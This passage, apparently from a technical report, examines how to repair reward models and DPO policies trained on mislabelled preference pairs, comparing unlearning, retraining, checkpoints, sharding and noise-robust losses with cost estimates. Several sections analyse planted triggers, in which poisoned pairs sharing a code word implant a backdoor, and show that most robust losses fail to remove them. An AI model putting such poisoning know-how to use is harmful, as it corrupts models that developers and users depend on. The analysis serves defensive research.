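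With U2A, the model scored far above the retrained one. Feng and colleagues count this as a success, and it is for their purpose, but it overshoots the goal of unlearning because the model no longer resembles one that never saw the answers. On SafeRLHF, its perplexity (which is lower for fluent text) rose from 7.6 to 17.9, compared with 10.4 for the retrained model.

The larger difference from repairing a reward model is that U2A treats every preference label as correct, so it may teach the policy to avoid the better answer in a mislabelled pair. The selection step could prevent this, since forgetting a good answer should lower the reward score, but only if the reward model that supplies the score hasn't learned the same error. U2A also leaves the developer's reward model unchanged, so in another round of reinforcement learning its faulty scores will push the policy back towards the old mistakes.

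Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can unlearn a preference pair directly from a policy, because the pair is a comparison and the policy only produces single answers. This is true of policies trained to imitate answers or maximize a score, but too strong for those trained with DPO, which defines a margin for each pair from the policy's own probabilities. A DPO user could flip the label and continue training on the corrected pair, which may be a more natural repair than building a reward model just to unlearn from it.

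### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment, in 2026 or earlier, that unlearns known wrong labels from a trained reward model and compares the result with retraining. Most work on noisy preference labels deals with them during reward model training. For example, *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small set of clean labels to calibrate training on a large noisy set.

The experiment wouldn't need new methods or much money. Someone could start from small reward models like Wu's, flip labels in a pattern, and limit each repair method to a tenth of a pass over the data. The controls would be one model retrained on the retain set and another retrained on corrected labels. The test set should include carefully checked pairs of the kind that were flipped.

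Variation between training runs would make small differences even harder to measure. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the standard error of the change in Hard accuracy was 1.2 points with five runs of each version. With that much variation, a shortcut's accuracy on the affected pairs would have to be more than three points below that of retraining before five runs could reliably show the difference. The best shortcuts on image classifiers often came closer to retraining than that, so a study of reward models would probably need more runs, or need to compare the models' margins as well as their accuracy.

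## Is retraining a reward model costly enough to avoid?

Retraining a reward model usually isn't costly enough to avoid. The large savings from unlearning come from image classifiers, which train on the same pictures hundreds of times. *Forget or Fine-tune?*, for example, compared ten passes of repair with 200 passes of training. Developers usually train a reward model for one pass, or sometimes two, so unlearning can save much less. The expensive part of fixing a chatbot is retraining the policy, which is still necessary after unlearning repairs the reward model.

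### How many passes do developers make?

The practice of training reward models for only one pass over the data goes back at least to InstructGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trace it to Ouyang and colleagues' observation that a reward model's loss on test data can start rising after the first pass.

Most recent reports also favor a single pass over the preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for its reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, but got the best results from one pass. *Command A* (2025), from the AI company Cohere, describes one pass over about 4 million pairs, then a second stage on about 350,000 better ones. It reports that repeating the data made the reward model collapse. Wang and colleagues trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters with one pass over about 75,000 pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*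 (2026) recommends one pass and gives 100,000 to 500,000 pairs as a typical dataset.

The rule has exceptions. *RLBFF* (2025) used one pass for reward models that output a score, but three for generative reward models, which output their judgments as text. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), researchers trained many reward models on datasets of about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs, and eight of the best eighteen used two passes. Small datasets often get more passes, but retraining on them takes little compute anyway. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training policies, used three passes over 8,000 pairs, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used five passes over preferences for 1,000 prompts at a time.

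A rough calculation suggests that retraining is inexpensive. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). If each preference pair contains two texts of 1,000 tokens, one pass over 100,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁹ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under seven hours, for about $20 at $3 an hour. A 72-billion-parameter model would take 60 hours and cost $180. One pass over 26 million pairs with the smaller model would cost about $5,000.

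Finding the errors can cost far more than retraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5, so checking 10,000 suspect labels once would cost $20,000 to $50,000. Automated searches can also take more compute than retraining. Wang and colleagues used 2,000 chip-hours to score the training pairs for their 9-billion-parameter model, while retraining it once takes about six by the same rough calculation.

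### When does a shortcut save anything?

Suppose a developer trained a reward model for one pass over 100,000 pairs, and 10,000 of the labels turn out to be wrong. The table shows how many pairs each repair has to process.

| Repair | Pairs processed | Share of retraining cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain for one pass on the retain set | 90,000 | 100% |
| Retrain for one pass on corrected labels | 100,000 | 111% |
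| Fine-tune for ten passes on the retain set | 900,000 | 1,000% |
| Fine-tune for one pass on the 10,000 flipped pairs and 10,000 retained ones | 20,000 | 22% |

If every pair costs the same to process, a shortcut is cheaper when

repair passes × pairs per repair pass < training passes × pairs in the retain set.

Fine-tuning on the whole retain set therefore saves time only if it takes fewer passes than the original training. If the reward model was trained for one pass, fine-tuning has to stop partway through the retain set. If a share f of the labels is wrong and the original training took E passes, a repair that mixes the flipped pairs with an equal number of retained ones saves time if it takes fewer than E(1 − f) / (2f) passes. When E = 1, this limit is 49.5 passes if 1% of labels are wrong, 4.5 if 10% are wrong, and one if a third are wrong.

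Some unlearning methods save little compute over retraining because they first need gradients over most or all of the training set. SSD shrinks the weights most specific to the forget set. To find them, it measures every weight's importance using gradients for all 100,000 pairs, which takes about as much compute as retraining. RELOAD needs the gradient over the whole retain set of 90,000 pairs. A developer could estimate either quantity from a sample, but would then have to check that the repair still works.

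Finding settings that work for a new repair method also takes compute. If the 20,000-pair repair takes five attempts, it processes 100,000 pairs, more than retraining, which can reuse settings that already worked. A developer who wants to confirm that the repaired reward model matches a retrained one has to retrain anyway.

### What does one pass leave behind?

When training is short, unlearning saves less, but there is also less to unlearn. Suppose a mislabeled pair shares no features with any other pair and starts with a margin of zero. Suppose also that each training pass moves the margin d by the strength of the loss, 1 − sigmoid(d), and that each repair pass uses the same step size. The table shows how far the model learns the error and how many repair passes bring the margin back to zero or below.

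| Training passes | Margin learned | Passes to undo by flipping | Passes to undo by gradient ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3 | 12 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 6 | 205 |

Gradient ascent retraces the path of training, so it needs about as many passes as training did. Wang and colleagues show that flipping the labels gives a gradient e^d times as strong, where d is the margin. That is 1.6 times as strong at a margin of 0.5 and about 200 times at 5.3. After a single training pass, the choice between the two methods matters much less than it did for image classifiers.

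Zhu and colleagues show how a single label can distort a reward model trained to convergence. In their example, the dataset compares answer A with answer B 1,000 times but with answer C only once, and A is better than both by 1 point. There is a 27% chance that the one judge who compares A with C prefers C. If so, training to convergence puts C infinitely far above A, because no other label limits the margin, whereas a single pass over the data moves C's score only slightly.

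Reward models retain traces of individual preference pairs even after one pass over the training data. For each of two datasets, with 57,900 and 137,000 pairs, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets. Each pair was used to train 20 models and withheld from the other five, so they could compare how well models predict labels they have and haven't seen. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, including the second, so the models had already learned something about particular pairs from the first. Held-out accuracy was highest after one pass, at 65% and 72%, and fell to 63% and 69% after three.

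Much of what the models memorised was easy pairs, where the user strongly preferred one answer, and quirks of the dataset, such as which chatbot wrote the answer. They also memorised labels that broke their general rules, such as a preference for a very short answer over a long one. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't plant wrong labels, but this last finding suggests that a model would store a wrong label favouring the shorter answer as an exception, though less firmly if training is short. If the wrong label favoured the longer answer, it would strengthen a rule the model already uses, and removing that one pair would barely weaken the rule.

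One-pass training makes isolated mistakes easier to remove, but those did little harm in the first place, and it doesn't protect against a trigger. If 1,000 planted pairs share a trigger and all push the same weight, one pass over them has the same effect as 1,000 passes over one isolated pair, and the margin in the simple model above reaches 6.9. The repair is quick for the same reason. Training on eight of the pairs with their labels flipped brings the margin below zero, and training on the other 992 would push it much too far the other way. A real network won't generalise so perfectly from one planted pair to the next, but a developer should still check the margin often during such a repair.

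### Cheaper ways to retrain exactly

A developer can also retrain with less computation, for example by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate points in training, and restarting from the last one before the first wrong label. In one-pass training, a checkpoint depends only on the pairs that came before it, so the result exactly matches full retraining without the wrong labels if the developer also saved the optimizer's internal state and the order of the data. The main limitation of such methods, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), is that they can't help with a model whose developer didn't prepare for them.

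Checkpoints save little if the errors are scattered. With ten wrong pairs in random positions, the first comes on average one eleventh of the way through, so the developer must repeat about 91% of the training. Checkpoints help more when a faulty batch arrives late. In Cohere's two-stage recipe, an error confined to the second stage would require repeating only 350,000 of about 4.35 million pairs, or 8%. But Cohere moved model-generated labels that contradicted its human annotators into the first stage, so the more doubtful labels came early.

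Another way to reduce retraining is to split the data into parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each. The best-known version is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which combines the outputs of all the models. If a label is wrong, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With ten shards, correcting a fault confined to one shard takes a tenth of the training. But ten errors scattered at random affect 6.5 of the ten shards on average, so putting all the pairs from one annotator or vendor in the same shard would work better than splitting the data at random.

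*SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning, notes that using more shards reduces the compute needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that the combined model gets less accurate as the shard models diverge, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such methods are rarely practical for large language models. Sharding a reward model also slows reinforcement learning, which may use the reward model hundreds of thousands of times. With ten shards, every answer needs ten scores, so sharding saves compute when retraining the reward model, which takes little, but adds compute to reinforcement learning, which takes much more. *Towards Machine Unlearning for Paralinguistic Speech Processing* (2025) avoids this by averaging the shard models' weights into a single model, but its experiments used speech models.

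An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged, so storing several models takes less space. Verhoeven and colleagues used adapters with 22.5 million weights, about 2% of the total. They cite earlier studies in which adapters memorised less of the training data than full fine-tuning did, so adapters may also make wrong labels easier to remove. But adapters reduce the arithmetic in training by only about a third. Training skips the gradients for the unchanged weights, but it still has to run each text through the whole model and send gradients back through it.

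Training only the final layers saves much more computation. The reward model in *OR Else* consists of a language model, which training leaves unchanged, and a small scoring network with about a million weights. A developer could therefore run every answer through the language model once, save the results and retrain only the scoring network. By the same rule of thumb, retraining it takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the arithmetic needed to run the answers through the language model again. Exact retraining would then take less computation than almost any unlearning method. But such a reward model can use only the features the language model already has, which may make it less accurate.

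### The policy costs more than the reward model

The policy keeps what it learned from the faulty scores until it is trained again, no matter how the developer repairs the reward model. Liu and colleagues trained the policy again in their second step. This requires generating and scoring new answers as well as training on them, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 256,000 answers.

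*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that training InstructGPT's reward model took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. It puts the reward model and reinforcement learning together at about 0.2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so the reward model would account for about 0.4% of the computation in those two stages. However, the estimate counts one text per prompt, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each. Counting them all raises the reward model's share to between 1.5% and 3.5%. A repair that takes 22% as much computation as retraining the reward model would then save less than 3% of the computation needed to repeat both stages. The saving will differ for other systems, particularly if the reward model is much larger than the policy.

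The developer can restart the policy from the original fine-tuned model or continue from the current one. Continuing looks cheaper, but the result depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. Zhu and colleagues give the formula for the policy that fully trained reinforcement learning should reach:

P(answer) is proportional to reference probability × e^(λ × score),

where λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the original model writes each half the time, and λ is 2. A should score 2 points higher, but the faulty reward model scores B 2 points higher. The faulty policy then writes A only 1.8% of the time. Restarting with the repaired reward model raises this to 98.2%.

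Continuing to train the faulty policy also ends with it writing A 98.2% of the time, if the penalty is still measured against the original model. This may take a while, because the policy at first writes A about once in 55 attempts, and the repaired reward model can reward A only when the policy writes it. If the developer makes the faulty policy the new reference, the correct scores just cancel the effect of the wrong ones, and the policy ends up writing A half the time.

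Restarting from an earlier checkpoint of the policy may work better. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained on math problems with entirely noisy data peaked after about 200 steps and then got worse, while one trained on clean data kept improving until about step 600. Those experiments didn't use a reward model trained on preferences, but they suggest that it matters how long a policy trains on noisy data.

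Small differences between a repaired and a retrained reward model may not affect the policy's general ability. *RewardBench 2* compared policies trained with 17 reward models. Many of the reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on its benchmark produced similarly good policies, judged by average performance over nine tasks. That average could easily miss a trigger or a bias on one subject, so the developer still has to test the affected prompts.

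The results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. A developer who moves to a new base model therefore has a reason to retrain the reward model anyway. Cohere already does something similar by training reward models on its latest checkpoints as the chatbot develops. If a developer retrains on a schedule like this, a shortcut such as unlearning only has to work until the next retraining.

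The faulty scores may also have affected more than the policy. Cohere uses reward models to choose answers for later fine-tuning and to create new preference pairs, so wrong scores could put bad examples into other datasets. But if a developer uses the reward model only for best-of-N, where it picks among finished answers, the repair takes effect immediately and no policy needs retraining.

### What changes with DPO?

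With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), there is only one model to repair. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model but calculates the margin from the policy's probabilities:

margin = β × [log(P(A) / P₀(A)) − log(P(B) / P₀(B))],

where A is the answer labelled better, P₀ is the probability under the original fine-tuned model, and β is a setting that controls the scale.

Retraining means going back to the original model and running DPO on the corrected labels. The policy doesn't have to generate any answers, and the developer can save and reuse the original model's probabilities because flipping a label doesn't change them. Retraining therefore takes about as much compute as retraining a reward model of the same size, and the same break-even condition applies. Argilla did this with Notus. However, every policy trained on the wrong labels has to be repaired separately.

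Using DPO instead of a reward model doesn't necessarily reduce quality much. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine tasks and a DPO version reached 60.3. The best policy trained with a reward model did better, but most policies trained with decent reward models only matched the DPO version.

Some developers, including Cohere for its Command A chatbot, train the reward model and the chatbot on the same preference pairs. A wrong label could then reach the chatbot directly as well as through the reward model's scores. Correcting only the reward model would leave the direct effect in place.

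## Can the wrong labels be left in and corrected for?

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong, but not which ones, can train the reward model with a loss that allows for the errors. This works for random flips at a known rate, the least harmful kind of error. Shared biases mostly remain after such corrections. Planted triggers also remain, and one correction makes them stronger.

### Random flips at a known rate

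Suppose each label has the same probability h of being reversed. The developer wants a corrected loss C whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss L on the true label. The same has to hold if the other answer is really the better one, which gives two conditions:

(1 − h) × C(true) + h × C(reversed) = L(true)

h × C(true) + (1 − h) × C(reversed) = L(reversed)

Solving them gives, for whichever label is in the dataset,

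C(label) = ((1 − h) × L(label) − h × L(flipped label)) / (1 − 2h).

Substituting this into the first condition confirms it. The L(reversed) terms cancel, and the coefficient of L(true) is ((1 − h)² − h²) / (1 − 2h), which equals 1.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this loss to DPO and to reward models. For a pair with margin d, L(flipped label) is larger than L(label) by exactly d, so the formula simplifies to

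C(label) = L(label) − d × h / (1 − 2h).

At a margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. With h = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. With four correct labels for every wrong one, the corrected losses average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

The corrected values are right on average, but they scatter more as h approaches one half. Their variance is h(1 − h)d² / (1 − 2h)². At a margin of 1, the standard deviation is 0.67 with 20% flips, 2.4 with 40% and 25 with 49%. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2h keeps the variance bounded, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, but it shrinks the average by the same factor, so the signal is no clearer. The correction restores the size of the margins that random flips shrink, but it can't recover the lost information, so training with 40% flips still requires about 25 times as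 many labels as clean labels would.

The corrected loss also adds a constant h / (1 − 2h) to the push of every label, which is 0.33 when 20% of labels are flipped. Wrong labels therefore push harder in the wrong direction than they do under the uncorrected loss, and the method works only because correct labels outnumber them. The extra push doesn't shrink as a pair's margin grows, so the margin can grow without limit if no other label opposes it.

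This makes it dangerous to overestimate h. In the earlier case, with a true margin of 2 and 20% flips, ordinary training gives a margin of 0.99. A developer who assumes 15% flips gets 1.56, and one who assumes 25% gets 3.10. If the developer assumes 30%, the loss has no minimum. The correction would be most natural for a batch from one vendor in which a software fault had reversed a random share of the labels. The developer could check 200 labels from that batch, which would estimate a 20% flip rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and then correct that batch alone.

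Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on a reward model, using 10,000 pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. They then trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews, and graded the results with the sentiment classifier that had supplied the true preferences. The average grade was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. Label smoothing, which trains on a target of 1 − h instead of 1, reached 0.87. This improvement over the ordinary loss is a little surprising, because smoothing has the same effect on average as flipping the labels a second time. Smoothing also stops the model from becoming certain about any single pair, which may explain the improvement.

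### When the flip rate differs from pair to pair

Preference data rarely has a single flip rate, and the rate for each pair usually can't be inferred from the labels alone. If 73% of labels favour answer A, the true split may be 73 to 27 with no errors, or 88 to 12 with 20% of labels flipped. *CleanRM* therefore uses a small set of clean labels, equal to 5% of the training data in its experiments. It trains a network to predict each label's chance of being wrong, so that the corrected labels match the clean set as closely as possible.

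The experiments used labels that mark single answers as good or bad, instead of comparisons between pairs. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On HelpSteer, with flip rates that varied between answers, CleanRM's R² was 0.343. Using one estimated rate for every answer reduced it to 0.100.

Xu and colleagues try to do without clean labels. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each pair its own flip probability ε and puts it inside the logarithm:

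loss = −log((1 − ε) × sigmoid(d) + ε × (1 − sigmoid(d))).

When ε is below one half, a label that the model strongly contradicts has little effect. At one half the label has no effect, and above one half FA-DPO in effect flips it, training the model toward the rejected answer. A small logistic regression estimates ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is to the policy, and the policy's scores. Training alternates between updating this estimator and updating the policy.

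The table adds two other losses to the earlier Pythia-1B results for ordinary DPO. Figures are accuracy in percent on clean test pairs.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 20% flips | 40% flips | HH_Golden, 20% flips | 40% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 58.6 | 51.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate | 61.7 | 47.7 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 69.8 | 70.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

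FA-DPO almost eliminated the damage, while the correction for random flips did no better than ordinary DPO at the higher rate. However, the test suited FA-DPO because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic formula that its estimator uses, and real annotators may not follow such a formula. Even restricted to the length features, the estimator predicted flip probabilities that had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones.

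The two theoretical guarantees also depend on each other, since one assumes accurate flip probabilities to get the right policy and the other assumes an accurate policy to get the right flip probabilities. Xu and colleagues address this by training the estimator early, when the policy has learned general patterns but not yet the errors. Without this warm-up, accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped fell from 98.6% to 85.0% in one comparison.

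### Ignoring labels that look out of place

Other methods look for labels that don't fit with the rest of the data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, introduce R3M, which assumes that wrong labels are rare exceptions. R3M adds an offset δ to each pair's margin, so that a large offset can explain a wrong label without any change to the reward model. Each point of offset incurs a penalty c, which keeps most offsets at zero:

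loss = −log sigmoid(d + δ) + c × |δ|.

The best offset is log(1/c − 1) − d, or zero if that is negative. With c = 0.75, a pair gets an offset only when the reward model contradicts its label by more than 1.1 points. Beyond that point, the label's push stays at c. R3M therefore amounts to ordinary training with a cap on each label's push.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that if few enough labels are wrong, the learned rewards are about as accurate as those learned from clean data. But the proof uses a penalty equivalent to c = 1, at which the best offset is always zero and R3M is the same as ordinary training. The guarantee therefore isn't evidence that the offsets help.

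The experiments are better evidence. On three simulated robots with three kinds of error at three rates each, R3M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of 27 cases, though often by less than the variation between runs. When Llama 2 7B was trained with DPO on the original HH-RLHF labels, R3M raised its win rate from 59.9% to 64.1%. R3M gave about 1.2% of those pairs an offset, but that share isn't an error rate, because it depends on c and honest minority votes can receive offsets too. With c = 0.5, an honest vote split of 88 to 12 produces a margin of 2.62 instead of 2.

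SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, assumes that similar answers should have similar labels. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One set pairs the answers with their recorded labels, and the other pairs them with the reward model's current predictions. Two items differ more if their answers differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM makes only the closest matches, up to a quota equal to the estimated share of clean labels, and trains on those. A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar answers usually stays unmatched and has no influence on training.

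Pan and colleagues froze a public reward model and trained a small scoring network on its internal features, again with single answers labelled good or bad. They flipped 20% of the labels and compared 17 methods, including ordinary training. The table gives R² on clean test labels for six of these methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
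| F-correction: estimated flip rates inside the loss | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-Teaching: two networks select low-loss examples for each other | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CSGN: a model of how the errors arise | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE: softened labels for each example | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM came first on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE on UltraFeedback is tiny. Its larger lead over ordinary training may have little to do with ranking. When 20% of labels are flipped, a model that should output a probability p learns to output 0.2 + 0.6p, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged but increases the squared error. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this shrinkage alone would raise SelectiveRM's squared error from 0.057 to about 0.088, close to the 0.089 of ordinary training. A developer who knew the flip rate could undo the shrinkage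 by rescaling the outputs.

The trained policies give some sign that SelectiveRM ranks answers better. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 74.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, when trained with SelectiveRM's scores, compared with 72.7% when trained with an ordinary reward model's scores. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, rescales the scores within each group of answers, so shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

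Although Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the particular prompt and answer, their main test used the same flip rate for every label. The CleanRM paper ran a harder test, in which flip rates varied between answers. SelectiveRM scored 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769 on the same three datasets, almost as high as before. CleanRM scored 0.343, 0.483 and 0.803 with the help of its clean labels.

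### Shared biases and planted triggers

In each of the two earlier examples, 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs (1%) have wrong labels, and the errors share a pattern. The length-bias example also has 2,000 clean pairs that offer the same kind of choice as the mislabeled ones, while in the trigger example no clean pair contains the attacker's code word. The table shows the better answer's lead when each correction uses the true overall error rate. The lead should be 2 in every case.

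| Loss | 20% random flips | Length bias | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.35 | −4.96 |
| Corrected loss | 2.00 | 0.36 | −8.42 |
| FA-DPO's formula with one flip rate | 2.00 | 0.36 | −4.95 |
| R3M with c = 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.61 | −4.96 |

Both corrections that use a flip rate repair the random flips completely but barely affect the length bias. To restore the lead of 2, they would have to use a flip rate of about 39% on the affected pairs and zero on the rest.

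R3M helps a little more, but only because it strengthens whichever side has the majority, and 59% of these labels still favour the better answer. If the biased annotators had been in the majority, R3M would have strengthened the bias.

The corrected loss makes the trigger worse because the labels on prompts with the code word all point the same way. At a 1% flip rate, a few labels should favor the worse answer even if the other is much better. When none do, the best fit is an even larger margin, limited only by the penalty on large weights. R3M doesn't change the trigger because the reward model fits the planted labels well, so R3M never gives them an offset.

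FA-DPO could in principle do better by assigning the planted pairs a high flip probability, but none of its features detects a code word. It can't capture a bias towards long answers either, because its features include the size of the length difference but not which answer is longer. A pair therefore gets the same flip probability whether the long or the short answer won, although annotators who favour long answers make errors only when the long one won. A developer could add a feature for which answer is longer, but would first have to suspect the bias.

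SelectiveRM's result would depend on whether the frozen features encode the code word. If they don't, the planted labels contradict those of similar answers and probably stay unmatched, but the scoring network couldn't have learned the trigger anyway. If they do, the planted examples resemble one another and their labels agree, so SelectiveRM would be unlikely to drop them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when an attacker's errors imitate a consistent preference.

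None of these papers tests a planted trigger. The harshest patterned errors are in Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments, where they reversed the most clear-cut comparisons. With a quarter of the labels reversed this way, the three robots trained with R3M achieved 21%, 26% and 16% of the return they achieved with the true reward. This was better than the 9%, 21% and 8% they achieved with the ordinary loss, but the robots still failed.

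### Could a short fine-tune with such a loss repair a trained model?

Correcting for wrong labels that stay in the data probably isn't enough by itself. If the reward model has already learned a wrong label with a margin of 2, ordinary training increases that margin with a strength of 0.12. R3M does the same, FA-DPO's formula increases it with a strength of 0.09 at a flip probability of 0.2, and the corrected loss does so with a strength of 0.45. Any improvement has to come from clean pairs that contradict the error, as in fine-tuning on the retain set, but here the wrong labels are still in the data and counteract it.

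FA-DPO would push the margin down if it estimated a flip probability above one half. But it learns to recognise errors early in training, before the model has fitted them, whereas a repair would start afterwards. R3M and SelectiveRM also rely on disagreement between the model and the label, which training on the wrong labels has already reduced. These losses should therefore work better when the developer retrains from the original starting point.

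Random flips are the exception, because the trained model still ranks most pairs correctly. In that case, a corrected fine-tune would mainly enlarge the margins, which a developer can also do by rescaling the scores or adjusting the penalty in the policy's training. Rescaling wouldn't remove other side effects, such as the growing reliance on length that Wu found. The correlation between length and score reached 0.39 when half the labels were flipped, a rate at which the corrected loss is undefined.

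None of these papers applies its loss to a reward model already trained on the wrong labels and compares the result with retraining. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) comes closest. It trains a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning, first with the ordinary loss and then with noise-robust losses over several stages, and revises labels that the model confidently rejects. This relies on an earlier filter having removed most of the errors, so that when the model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the model. A reward model that has learned a shared bias or a trigger would confidently accept the wrong labels, and might reject correct ones that contradict them.
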